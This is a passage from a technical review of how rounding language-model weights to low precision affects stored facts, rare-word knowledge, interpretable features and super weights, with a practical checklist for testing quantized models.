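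The more robust finding is that ternary models store much less even when training goes well. With the better schedule, retention was between 0.24 and 0.26 at 10, 25 and 50 million parameters. Kumar and colleagues' formula for effective parameters predicts about 0.25 when extended to ternary weights, although they hadn't trained models below 3 bits. Starting from a trained 16-bit model didn't help, because converting it to ternary weights destroyed about 90% of its stored knowledge within 25 exposures, and it then relearned only as much as a ternary model trained from scratch. Nobody has explained why ternary models stop at about a quarter.

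These results all come from models with at most 50 million parameters, trained on more facts about invented people than the models could store. The collapse also depends on how training passes gradients through the rounding step, and two alternatives to the usual method avoided it. It is unknown whether ordinary text contains anything like the unlearnable month.

### Recalling real facts

In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked three large models the same 9,696 questions before and after rounding. The questions covered 26 kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or a person's mother. They rounded the models with GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes, a simpler integer method. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

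| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.3 | 63.0 and 63.2 | 60.1 to 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.1 | 73.0 and 73.1 | 70.3, 70.6 and 25.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.6 | 77.0 | 71.4 to 72.2 |

(The results label the Llama model rounded with GPTQ as 8-bit, but the list of models has it as 4-bit. Its score of 71.4 fits the 4-bit group, so the table puts it there.)

Rounding to 8 bits lowered scores by less than a point. At 4 bits, most versions of the Qwen models lost 2.5 to 3.2 points, and most versions of the Llama model lost 5.4 to 6.2. These losses are larger than the drop of about a point that Kurtić and colleagues found on benchmarks for a similar Llama model, but far smaller than the loss in Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which were filled to capacity. The second difference fits the idea that rounding harms full models more, but the models differ in too many other ways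 for this comparison to test it.

The 25.2% for one GPTQ version of the 14-billion-parameter model seems more likely to reflect a fault in how the rounded model responded to the prompts than a catastrophic loss of knowledge. The model still named the right language for 92% of countries, but its accuracy on people's mothers fell from 59% to 1%, and on the heads of companies from 58% to 2%. In a second test by the same researchers, with different prompts, it did about as well as the original. It scored 3 points lower on questions such as who sang a given song, and nearly 5 points higher on follow-up questions such as who the singer's mother is. It couldn't have answered these questions so well if it had lost facts of this kind.

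In the second test, the original Llama model answered 7.8% of the first kind of question correctly, while two rounded versions answered 22% and 24%. Rounding can't add facts, so the score must partly reflect whether a model gives its answer in the expected form.

Wang and colleagues' main results hardly support their conclusion that smaller models within a family lose more. With AWQ and bitsandbytes at 4 bits, both Qwen models lost between 2.5 and 2.8 points, and the only large difference comes from the suspect GPTQ version.

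They also observe that rounding tended to reduce accuracy more on the kinds of fact a model recalled less reliably at 16 bits. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model named every capital correctly at every precision. Its accuracy on people's mothers fell from 39% to between 32% and 34% at 4 bits, and on fathers from 45% to between 39% and 41%. But accuracy on the universities people attended stayed between 46% and 48%, and accuracy on how Pokémon evolve fell from 100% to between 89% and 95%.

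### Words a model can write but not define

In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) lowered precision below 4 bits and looked at rare words. They tested 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters in GGUF, a file format many people use to run models on their own computers. The lowest precision, Q2_K, uses about 2.6 bits per weight, with more bits for sensitive parts such as the embedding table and the output layer.

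They gave each model two tasks for each of 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous" and "recondite": write three sentences that include the word, and define it in one sentence. A program checked each definition against a list of about seven acceptable synonyms or phrases. Two other language models then graded all 98,409 definitions and agreed on 96.2% of them. A person who checked 65 definitions against dictionaries agreed with each grading model on 62.

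Granite-4.0-H-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song at 16 bits. When quantized to Q2_K, it replied that "dirge" is not a recognised English word, but when asked to use the word, it wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". The table compares several models at 16 bits and at Q2_K.

| Model | Rise in perplexity | Outputs that include the word | Correct definitions |
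|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 48% | 91% → 89% | 84% → 48% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 138% | 97% → 93% | 72% → 37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 158% | 89% → 58% | 82% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 145% | 78% → 53% | 87% → 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 95% → 91% | 90% → 87% |

The models in the first and last rows had nearly the same proportional rise in perplexity, but one lost 43.6% of its correct definitions and the other lost 3.6%. Across nine sets of files, larger rises in perplexity generally went with larger losses of definitions (rank correlation 0.96). Perplexity can therefore roughly rank the damage, but no particular rise marks the point where models start to lose definitions.

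Model size made the biggest difference. All seven models below 2 billion parameters that had a Q2_K version lost 20 to 67% of their correct definitions at that precision. Most models with about 3 billion parameters or more lost 14% or less. Two mixture-of-experts models with 7 and 8 billion parameters also lost little, although they use only 1 to 1.5 billion on each token. Total size therefore seems to matter more than the number of parameters used per token. The Q2_K files for Phi-3, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5-3B were useless and failed at both tasks. At 4 bits, the standard files showed no significant loss in any of the 27 models with at least a billion parameters.

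The contrast between writing and defining a word is less surprising than it sounds, because the writing prompt contains the word and the model only has to copy it. Even the sentence about a dirge through Europe counted as a success. The comparison with common words is better evidence because it uses the same task for both groups of words.

### Whether rare facts go first

Singh and colleagues gave 11 of the models 100 common words to define as well. Granite-4.0-H-1B lost 12% of its common definitions at Q2_K and 44% of its rare ones. For LFM2.5-1.2B the figures were 8% and 49%. Rare words suffered more in all eight models below 2 billion parameters, and the difference was statistically significant in six. (One of the eight has no Q2_K file, so its result is for 3 bits.)

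Among the 429 words, the rarer ones were also lost more often. Of the words that Granite-4.0-H-1B had defined correctly at 16 bits, it lost 57% of the rarest third and 37% of the least rare third. Six of seven small models showed a significant trend in this direction. The trend was weaker when the analysis included words the model had never defined correctly. Five of the seven models still showed a trend in the same direction, but only two results were significant.

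When small models are quantized to 2 to 3 bits, they tend to lose definitions of rare words before those of common ones. The reason is less certain. Singh and colleagues suggest that a word's meaning is stored with less redundancy when the model trains on few examples of it, so rounding errors destroy it sooner, but they didn't examine the weights. They also consider that the model may have only narrowly favored the right words before rounding, so a small disturbance was enough to change the answer. Measuring the probability of each token at 16 bits would help distinguish these explanations, but their software didn't record it.

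Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store facts that appear only 100 times in training at about 1 bit per parameter. This shows that such facts are learned less completely, but not that they are more easily lost at low precision once learned. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how rare their facts were.

However, Singh and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters under 11 compression methods and found that the models lost a larger share of their original accuracy on questions about popular people and things than on questions about obscure ones. Singh and colleagues see no conflict, because Wu and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and used larger models, which lost few rare words in Singh and colleagues' own tests. But given Wu and colleagues' results, there is no basis for assuming that models of ordinary size lose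 rare facts about the world first.

### How to check a quantized model

A useful check compares the rounded model with its own original, question by question:

1. **Choose the facts.** Write several hundred questions about what the model will have to recall in use, and include both common and obscure facts. Ask for written answers rather than a choice from a list. Put some questions in two or three different forms, because a change of prompt can reverse a result, as it did for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.
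2. **Run the original first.** Use the same model at 16 bits, with the same prompts and settings and no random sampling. If it doesn't fit in memory, an 8-bit version is a reasonable substitute for factual recall, but it hides any loss between 16 and 8 bits.
3. **Test the exact file.** Record its rounding method, its true number of bits per weight and which parts it leaves at higher precision. Two Q2_K files of Llama-3.2-1B from different suppliers lost 61% and 44% of their rare-word definitions. At 8 bits a brief check is usually enough. At 4 bits run the full set of questions, and below 4 bits expect losses, especially in models under 2 billion parameters.
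4. **Count changes in both directions.** Suppose that among 400 questions, 20 answers go from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. The score drops by only 3 points, but a split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. Compare common and obscure facts separately.
5. **Work out what kind of failure it is.** Meaningless output or an enormous rise in perplexity means that the file is unusable. At Q2_K, the perplexity of Qwen2.5-3B went from 9 to 21,797. Fluent but wrong answers that persist across different prompts suggest lost knowledge. If accuracy collapses with one form of question and not with another, look for a fault in the prompt or the file first.
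6. **For a model trained at low precision, measure during training too.** Mix invented facts into the training data and track the loss on each kind of fact separately. A total can't distinguish a model that has forgotten most of them from one that is confidently wrong about the month.

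## Judging whether meaning lies in exact values or in a coarse pattern

Since most models still work after rounding to 8 bits per weight, it is tempting to conclude that a network's meaning lies in a coarse pattern rather than in exact values, but that conclusion combines three separate claims:

1. The low-order digits of the weights carry nothing that the model uses.
2. The coarse values carry what it uses.
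3. Someone can read a single coarse value on its own and learn something the model knows.

Rounding experiments only partly support the claim about low-order digits. Allen-Zhu and Li's biography models kept all their measured knowledge at 8 bits but lost about two thirds of it at 4, so some of the digits in between mattered. A more sensitive test might find an effect at 8 bits too. Because GPTQ compensates for one weight's rounding error by adjusting other weights, some of the joint effect of the low-order digits may end up in the quantized codes.

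The evidence for the coarse values is more direct, since a rounded model contains little besides those values, its scales, and any parts left at 16 bits. But a working rounded model shows only that one particular set of coarse values is enough. Other sets, with different values in every position, might work equally well.

None of this shows whether a single coarse value has a meaning of its own. Suppose a network stores the answer to a yes/no question in two weights. Both receive an input of 1, so the output is their sum. A sum near 1 means yes, and a sum near −1 means no. The first weight is fixed at a random whole number from −6 to 6, and training sets the second so that the sum gives the right answer. If the first weight is 3, the second becomes −2 for yes or −4 for no.

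The first weight alone reveals nothing about the answer. The second alone reveals it in only 2 cases out of 13, at the ends of its range, where 6 or 7 must mean yes and −6 or −7 must mean no. The two weights together always determine the answer.

This network also works after its weights are rounded. Exact weights of 3.04 and −1.97 sum to 1.07, and rounded to whole numbers they sum to 1. The network needs only the coarse values, not the low-order digits, to produce its answer, but a reader can learn almost nothing from one coarse value alone.

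"Coarse" describes how precisely each weight is stored, not how much detail the whole pattern has. A model with 7 billion parameters at 4 bits each still stores 28 billion bits. At the measured capacities of 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, memorised data would fill 14 to 25 billion of those bits.

Even the coarsest part of a real weight, its sign, mostly dates from the random initialisation, as Sakai and Ichikawa found.

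### Different weights, same function

A more general argument against interpreting single values is that many different sets of weights compute the same function. The simplest way to get from one set to another is to reorder the neurons, or units, of a hidden layer and rearrange the next layer's weights to match, which leaves every output the same. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) describes this standard example.

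A layer of 10,000 neurons has 10,000! possible orders, or about $2^{118{,}000}$. With 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, it has 80 million weights, so the choice of order wastes only about 0.0015 bits of storage per weight. A position in the matrix has no fixed meaning, though, because the value in row 17, for example, depends on which neuron is there. Each neuron keeps its own weights when it moves, so it might still be possible to identify the neurons first and then interpret their weights one by one.

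Rotation is a bigger obstacle, because it changes the values themselves. Let $Q$ be a matrix that rotates a list of numbers without changing its length, so that $Q^\top$ rotates it back. Then

$$Wx = (WQ^\top)(Qx).$$

A layer with the rotated weights $WQ^\top$ gives the same output as the original if its inputs are rotated too. For example, weights of 0.7 and 0.1 with inputs of 1 and 2 give 0.9. One simple rotation (strictly, one that includes a reflection) replaces two numbers $a$ and $b$ with $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. It changes the weights to 0.566 and 0.424 and the inputs to 2.121 and −0.707, and the output is still 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9.

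*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a whole transformer. Each layer reads the hidden state and adds its output back. *QuaRot* rotates each matrix that writes to the hidden state and builds the reverse rotation into each matrix that reads from it. Before each layer, the model divides the hidden state by its length. Rotating the hidden state doesn't change its length, so this step still works once any scaling factors have been moved into the neighbouring weights. The model's output stays the same, apart from small numerical errors.

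A rotation of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million adjustable angles, so the equivalent networks form a large continuous family. After a random rotation, each weight is a mixture of 4,096 old ones. If someone had worked out what one weight meant in the original network, its value would be spread over thousands of positions in the rotated one.

Rotation preserves some quantities that depend on several weights together, such as the length of a neuron's input weight vector and the angle between any two neurons' vectors. If meaning depends only on what a network computes, it must lie in quantities like these rather than in the values of individual weights.

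This freedom also takes up little storage, since 8.4 million angles are about 0.12% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model. He and colleagues saved more, 3 to 5%, but in versions of OPT and Llama-2 that had been pruned with SliceGPT. This method adds matrices that allow two separate rotations in every block. An ordinary transformer doesn't allow separate rotations, because all its layers add to the same hidden state.

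### Why rotating before rounding helps

Two networks can compute the same function at full precision but behave differently after rounding, because rounding depends on the individual values, especially the largest in each group.

The earlier section on rounding used a group of four weights with an outlier: 0.11, −0.42, 0.07 and 7.0. In 4 bits the step is 1.0, and the three small weights round to zero. A four-number version of the rotation above turns the group into 3.38, −3.20, −3.69 and 3.73, so the step falls to 0.53. After rounding and rotating back, the recovered weights are 0, −0.53, 0 and 6.93. The second weight is no longer zero, and the total squared error falls from 0.193 to 0.035.

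QuIP, the first method to exploit this effect, describes how much a matrix of $m$ by $n$ weights stands to gain with a number $\mu$, the smallest value for which

$$\max_{ij}|W_{ij}| \le \mu\,\frac{\lVert W\rVert_F}{\sqrt{mn}}.$$

The fraction on the right is the root-mean-square weight, so $\mu$ measures how large the largest weight is relative to that average. In the group of four, rotation lowers $\mu$ from 2.00 to 1.06. *DFRot* (2024) describes the methods that followed. QuIP# replaced QuIP's random rotations with randomised Hadamard matrices, which are faster to apply. Their entries all have the same size. QuaRot relied on the fact that a network can absorb a rotation into its weights, and SpinQuant trained the rotation instead of choosing it at random.

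Ashkboos and colleagues used QuaRot to round the weights, activations and stored attention data of Llama-2 70B to 4 bits. Perplexity rose by at most 0.47, and the model kept 99% of its accuracy on standard tests. At 6 and 8 bits, simply rounding each number to the nearest available value, without using sample text for calibration, caused no measurable loss in Llama-2 models.

The choice of rotation can also affect how many facts a model keeps. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, compared two ways of rotating a list of 9,728 activations in Qwen3-4B. One method rotated the list in 19 blocks and the other rotated it all at once. Neither rotation changes the output of the unrounded model. With all activations rounded to 4 bits, accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell by 11.2 percentage points with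 the block rotation and 6.0 with the full rotation. When the weights were also rounded to 4 bits, the losses were 13.3 and 8.8 points, in a single run of each.

The number of bits a model needs therefore depends both on what it has learned and on the coordinates used to store it.

### Where coordinates do matter

The argument from rotation doesn't apply to the steps in a network that treat each number separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair first can give (0, 1.414), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back then gives (1, −1). Rotating the neurons of a ReLU layer therefore changes the function, whereas reordering them doesn't.

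Ashkboos and colleagues ran into this limit when they built QuaRot. They couldn't absorb a rotation of an MLP layer's neurons into the weights on both sides of the nonlinear function, so they added a separate rotation after that function, which the model has to compute each time it runs. The queries and keys in attention also needed extra rotations, because the model applies its position encoding to them after multiplying by the weights.

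Training also depends on the choice of coordinates. Adam, the usual optimiser, scales each weight's step according to that weight's own recent gradients. The activations of Llama-2 7B had large outliers in particular coordinates, and these vanished after a random rotation. If all directions in the hidden state were equivalent during training, we would not expect large values to line up with single coordinates.

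This makes it reasonable to study individual neurons, but their weights still can't be interpreted one at a time. Each input weight in an MLP layer connects a neuron to one coordinate of the hidden state, and the hidden state can be rotated, unlike the neurons. Finding out what a neuron responds to requires all of its input weights, which together define a direction in the hidden state.

### Features and neurons after rounding

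Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks used to find such directions in a model's activations. They represent each hidden state as a combination of a few directions out of thousands. These directions, called features, often match concepts that people can describe.

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tested whether features survive rounding. For Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, Duan ran the same text through the original and rounded versions of each model, used the same published autoencoder on both versions, and compared how strongly each feature responded at every token. A feature counted as surviving if its responses in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9. All rounding was to the nearest value, with one scale per output channel.

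| Bits per weight | Pythia: change in perplexity | Pythia: features surviving | Gemma: change in perplexity | Gemma: features surviving | Gemma: correlation below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +71% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +371% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

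At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though 18.7% of its active features no longer met the threshold. At 6 bits, only 51.3% still met it, and perplexity rose or fell slightly depending on how Duan divided the text. He concludes that good perplexity is not enough to show that a rounded model still has the features people found in the original.

The small improvement in Gemma's perplexity is weak evidence about how a properly working model would behave, because the unrounded model was already performing very badly. Its perplexity was 459 in the main test and 46 in a second test with longer context. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 8.73 for the same model, also on Wikipedia text. They placed a beginning-of-text marker at the start of every passage, and the higher scores may be due to a missing marker. Whatever the cause, the same problem may also have affected the feature measurements.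 Pythia's perplexity got worse at every step, but at 7 bits it rose only 2.3%, while 13.7% of features fell below the threshold.

The survival rates also depend on the cutoff. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of features survive with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44% with a cutoff of 0.95. None of Gemma's features fell below a correlation of 0.5 at 6 bits, so Duan describes most of them as blurred rather than destroyed.

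A more basic objection is that the autoencoder was fitted to the unrounded model. If rounding slightly shifts or rotates the hidden state, the autoencoder may detect concepts less accurately even though they are still there. Fitting a new one creates another problem, because autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts find substantially different features. A better test might be to learn a simple correction from rounded to unrounded activations, apply it, and then use the original autoencoder. If most features recovered, the information would still be present, but in slightly different directions.

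The objection also has a limit, because the later layers of a rounded model are not refitted to its new activations. A shift that causes errors in the autoencoder could also cause errors in those layers. But Chen and colleagues found that later layers partly cancel earlier rounding errors, so a drop in correlation at one layer doesn't show how much of the disturbance reaches the output.

The most useful evidence on low-order digits comes from comparing rounding with pruning. Duan set the smallest 16 to 18% of the weights to zero, a share chosen to match the perplexity of 6-bit rounding, and left the rest exact. Although rounding changes the low-order digits of nearly every weight, the two methods damaged mostly the same features. In Pythia, 86% of the features that fell below the threshold under either method did so under both, compared with about 24% if the two sets had been unrelated. In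 Gemma, the figures were 79% and 37%.

The overlap between the features damaged by pruning and those damaged by rounding suggests that some features have weak signals, which any disturbance of the weights can obscure. If particular features depended on a code in the weights' last digits, pruning should have spared many of the features that rounding damaged. Duan's other measurements also support the weak-signal explanation. At 6 bits, only 5% of the features in the quarter of Gemma's features with the lowest peak responses survived, compared with 92% in the quarter with the highest.

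Sathyanarayanan and Xu found a similar pattern for facts when they rounded activations to 4 bits in four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Different settings tended to lose the same answers. They estimated roughly how widely known each answer was by counting how many of the other models gave it correctly. Each model lost 43 to 51% of the correct answers that none of the others gave. For answers that all the others gave, three of the models lost only 6 to 9%, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 19%. Unlike the study by Wu and colleagues in the previous section, this result suggests that obscure facts are lost first, although it concerns rounded activations rather than weights.

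*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025), an earlier study of individual neurons, had more reassuring results. It compared models of about 3 to 7 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits and found no drastic change. The share of "dead" neurons, whose activations stay close to zero on all the test data, hardly changed. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, it was 23.35% at 16 bits, 23.45% at 8 and 23.43% at 4.

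They also counted the neurons that contributed most to the models' answers on a reading-comprehension test. Across three layers, Llama-2 7B had 1,280 such neurons at 16 bits, 1,279 at 8 bits and 1,393 at 4 bits. Mistral-7B's count fell from 1,487 at 16 bits to 1,113 at 4 bits, mainly because the number in the first layer dropped from 513 to 142. Even when the counts are similar, they don't show whether the same neurons remained important.

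The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Duan compared each feature's responses token by token, while Singh and Sajjad mostly compared totals. Both found little change at 8 bits. Below 8 bits, rounding changes a model's internal responses well before the model stops working, so whether the low-order digits count as "used" depends on whether we look at those responses or at the output.

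### Single weights that can ruin a model

A few weights seem to contradict the idea that only the joint pattern matters. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting just one of these "super weights" to zero can raise a model's perplexity a thousandfold and reduce its test accuracy to the level of guessing.

According to *The Super Weight*, Apple's summary of its own researchers' work, the super weight in Llama-7B is in an early MLP layer and produces an extremely large activation. Connections between layers carry this activation through the rest of the network, where it lowers the probability of common words such as "the". Without the super weight, these words become far too likely and the text turns to nonsense. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, makes little difference.

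Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the test on ten models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026). In five of them, they removed between one and six weights at positions that Yu and colleagues had identified, and all five models collapsed. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose from 13 to about 48,000. In the other five, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, they removed the two largest weights, which had no effect. Llama-3.2-1B's perplexity was 11.96 before and after.

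The test by Subramanian and colleagues can't show that the effect is not universal, as they conclude, because it chose weights by size. Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for sudden spikes in the activations, and had already found that removing large weights is often harmless. Llama-3-8B collapsed when the weights were chosen by activation spikes, while its close relative Llama-3.1-8B was unharmed when they were chosen by size. The five unharmed models may still have super weights elsewhere.

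Some evidence suggests that models differ in how much they depend on super weights. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) removed candidate super weights from several mixture-of-experts models, and only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text. Its three super weights were in the same experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had identified as essential. In that study, removing 3 of the 6,144 experts made Qwen3-30B-A3B repeat itself. Wesel suggests that whether super weights form depends on how a model spreads its training text across experts, and perhaps on the optimiser, but he tested neither idea.

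None of these experiments shows that a super weight has to be exact. Setting it to zero changes it by 100%, while storing it in BF16 changes it by less than half a percent. Deletion therefore shows that the weight's size matters, but doesn't test whether its last digits do. Ordinary rounding tends to preserve the largest weight in each group, because that weight sets the scale. A more relevant test would change a super weight by 1%, 5% and 20% and measure the loss each time.

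The closest existing evidence comes from another experiment by Subramanian and colleagues, who trained only 100 of OLMo-1B's most important weights on science questions. Accuracy fell from 61% to 25%, the level of guessing. In their experiments of this kind, the trained weights changed by about 8% on average, and about a third changed by more than 10%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers instead raised accuracy to 64%, although they ran this comparison only once. So moderate changes to a few weights can ruin a model. But training determined these changes together, so they are a poor substitute for random rounding errors.

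Small errors near a super weight can also matter. Ren, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models*, studied a format that stores weights in blocks of eight. It reproduced the super weight well but introduced small errors in the nearly zero weights beside it. Those weights multiply the same enormous activation, which amplified the errors. In Llama-2 7B, one such column of weights caused 0.020 of the 0.067 total rise in loss. Storing four columns at 16-bit precision solved the problem and added only 0.00003 bits per weight on average.

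This is the clearest case here in which fine differences between weights matter. As with the weights that AWQ protects, the precision these weights need depends on the size of their inputs, which you can't tell from the weights alone.

### Keeping one weight in a hundred exact

Keeping a small share of the weights exact can also make a model usable after very coarse rounding. In *LegoLM*, Bingham (2026) replaced the weights of Mistral-7B with eight values shared by the whole model. A clustering algorithm placed these values where most of the weights lie. The resulting model was useless, but it worked again when he kept the 1% of weights farthest from their nearest shared value exact. The table gives perplexities calculated from the percentage changes he reports.

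| How the weights were stored | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original weights | 5.01 |
| 8 clustered values for the whole model | about 13,000 |
| The same, with 1% of weights exact | 5.72 |
| The same, with 3% exact | 6.10 |
| The same, with 5% exact | 5.91 |
| 16 evenly spaced values per row | 5.90 |
| 256 clustered values per layer | about 47,000 |
| The same, with 1% of weights exact | 5.01 |

The other rows suggest that the important 1% need available values that cover their range, rather than all their digits. The model failed with 256 clustered values, as many as an 8-bit format provides, but worked with only 16 evenly spaced values because these extended to the largest weight in each weight matrix row.

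Range therefore seems to matter more than precision. When the available values cluster where most weights lie, rounding shrinks an outlier to the outermost value. The best eight values for a Gaussian distribution reach only about 2.2 standard deviations from zero, so a weight 20 standard deviations from zero would lose nearly 90% of its size. With 16 evenly spaced values, an outlier stays roughly the same size, with an error of at most about 7% of the largest weight in the row.

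Bingham didn't test whether the rescue still works when the outliers are rounded. If keeping the 1% at 4 or 5 bits over a wide range worked as well as keeping them exact, that would confirm that their low-order digits don't matter. The result with 16 evenly spaced values suggests it would work nearly as well.

Cui and Wang (2024), in *Cherry on Top*, also found that a small group of weights has far more influence than the rest in many models, and designed a method that keeps those weights at high precision. But a weight's influence depends on its place in the network, because the same value elsewhere might have almost no effect.

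### Small differences from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a finished model, for example to follow instructions, often changes each weight by much less than a 4-bit rounding step. Fine-tuned models still behave very differently from the originals, so the low-order digits of the weights must carry some information.

*BitDelta* (2024) shows how little detail these changes need. The method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and keeps only the sign of each difference, with one scale $\alpha$ per weight matrix:

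$$W_{\text{fine}} \approx W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(W_{\text{fine}} - W_{\text{base}}).$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.0002, every weight in the matrix moves up or down by 0.0002. After a short adjustment of the scales, the compressed models scored within 1 to 2 points of the fully fine-tuned ones on a truthfulness test and a school mathematics test, so one bit per weight was enough for most of what these tests measure.

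So small differences between weights can matter a great deal without having to be exact. Fine-tuning leaves its own coarse pattern, made up of changes much smaller than the weights themselves. At one bit per weight, that pattern still takes up 7 billion bits in a model with 7 billion weights, and a single plus or minus sign in it is no easier to interpret than a single weight.

Such a pattern can survive rounding to steps much larger than the changes themselves. Suppose fine-tuning moves 4,096 weights by 0.0002 each, always in the direction that raises a certain output. With inputs of size 1, the output rises by 0.82. Suppose also that the weights are spread evenly between the allowed values when they are rounded to steps of 0.01, before and after fine-tuning. About 98% of the rounded weights stay the same, because each change is only a fiftieth of a step. The other 82 or so cross a rounding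 boundary and move by a full 0.01 each, so the output still rises by about 0.82, give or take 0.09.

The change survives here because thousands of small shifts add up. A smaller change, or one whose effects partly cancel, can disappear in the rounding error. Researchers have found that rounding can undo a small edit meant to remove knowledge from a model.
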